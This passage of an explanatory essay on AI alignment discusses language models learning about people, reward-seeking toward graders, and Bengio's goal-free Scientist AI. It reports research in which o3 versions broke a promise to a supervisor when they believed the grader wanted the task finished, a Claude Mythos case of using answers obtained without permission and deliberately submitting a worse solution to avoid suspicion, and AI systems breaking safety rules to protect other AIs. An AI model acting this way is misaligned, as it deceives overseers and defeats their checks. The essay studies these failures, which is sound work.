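Kumar and Garrabrant list reasons why such a system would be hard to build and to use. The designer of a transit system needs to know how far passengers will walk and how long they will wait. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. People also forget to mention things they care about when they write down a goal, and a system that understands people can fill the gaps. Shah went further and argued that the most useful AI systems would be the ones that knew most about what people want.

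### Training on text and approval

The AI systems that now do the most in science, such as the Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are language models rather than STEM AI. They learn by predicting what people have written. Knowing what a writer wants and how the reader will react helps in predicting the next line of a quarrel or a grant proposal, so a language model learns a good deal about people before anyone gives it a technical goal.

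An AI may also have picked up some human motives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so doesn't help with any task a user has set. This explanation has not been established.

After this stage, developers train the model further by rewarding answers that score well with people or with a grader, an automated program that judges the model's work. The model can raise its score by doing better work or by learning what the judge rewards. In the toy model, this is like scoring the AI on acceptance alone, whether or not the result is sound. The chance of acceptance is $1 - (1-a)x$, which is highest when $x$ is zero, so the AI scores best by doing no technical work. Real graders reject much bad work, so the incentive to neglect technical work is weaker in practice, but it remains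 wherever a grader can't tell good work from bad.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training makes a model follow its grader when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. This is hard to observe because the two usually match in ordinary training, so the researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models false beliefs about both. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models had no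 behaviour to copy.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept or broke its word depending on what it believed the grader wanted, against its developer's stated wishes. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model had to choose whether to falsify a report. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On harmless questions of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15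 in another.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some tasks. The researchers checked their method on three models, each trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most tests but did less well with the model trained to please users. They also can't be sure that the invented documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change.

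The results support a limited version of step 3. Training taught the model to pay attention to whoever decides its score, although nobody intended this. But the model did what it inferred the grader wanted and did not try to change the grader's mind. In Latour's terms, it served an existing interest. Recruiting a reluctant ministry or keeping a group of volunteers together would take much more skill.

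Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing that comes closer to managing an audience. A version of Claude Mythos had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model used what it knew about its judges to make their check less informative, which is the kind of failure Kumar and Garrabrant had feared.

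### An AI with nothing to win

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed another solution, an AI that has knowledge of people but no goals. They argue that an agent must have intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Their Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it would only output the probability that a statement is true, and it would have no preference about what happened next.

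It could still help with experiments. Given some data, the system would assign probabilities to several competing theories and propose the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would carry out the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. The system would never have to persuade anyone to run an experiment, though the scientists who used it would still need a laboratory and somebody to pay for it.

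An AI that only answers questions can still influence people, because they act on the answers. If its training rewards long-run accuracy, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. An election forecast could also help bring about the result it predicts. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI about an imaginary world in which nobody ever sees its answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The system's training data would record most human writing as a claim that somebody made. From "a politician said that the bridge is safe", the system would learn only that the politician said so, and would have to estimate separately how likely the bridge is to be safe. Training would never reward an answer for pleasing a user or for what happened after people heard it. The system could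 therefore predict how a voter would react to a speech without gaining anything from the reaction.

They also put the chance that training would accidentally produce a dangerous system at no more than $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous systems among all possible systems that do equally well in training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one system in a billion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to do serious harm, and nothing in its training would push it towards doing so. But they have not measured either number, and they describe what a method for sorting claims from facts must achieve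 without giving a finished one.

The design denies step 1 only for the predictor itself, which has no goals and therefore no goal that includes uptake. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to reach some goal, acting on the answers and reporting what happened. The user could also ask it for propaganda tailored to particular voters. They propose using a second copy to block dangerous answers, but their 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. If someone built such an agent and told it to get a new drug into use, it would again have a reason to recruit people, and it could ask the predictor how each of them was likely to respond.
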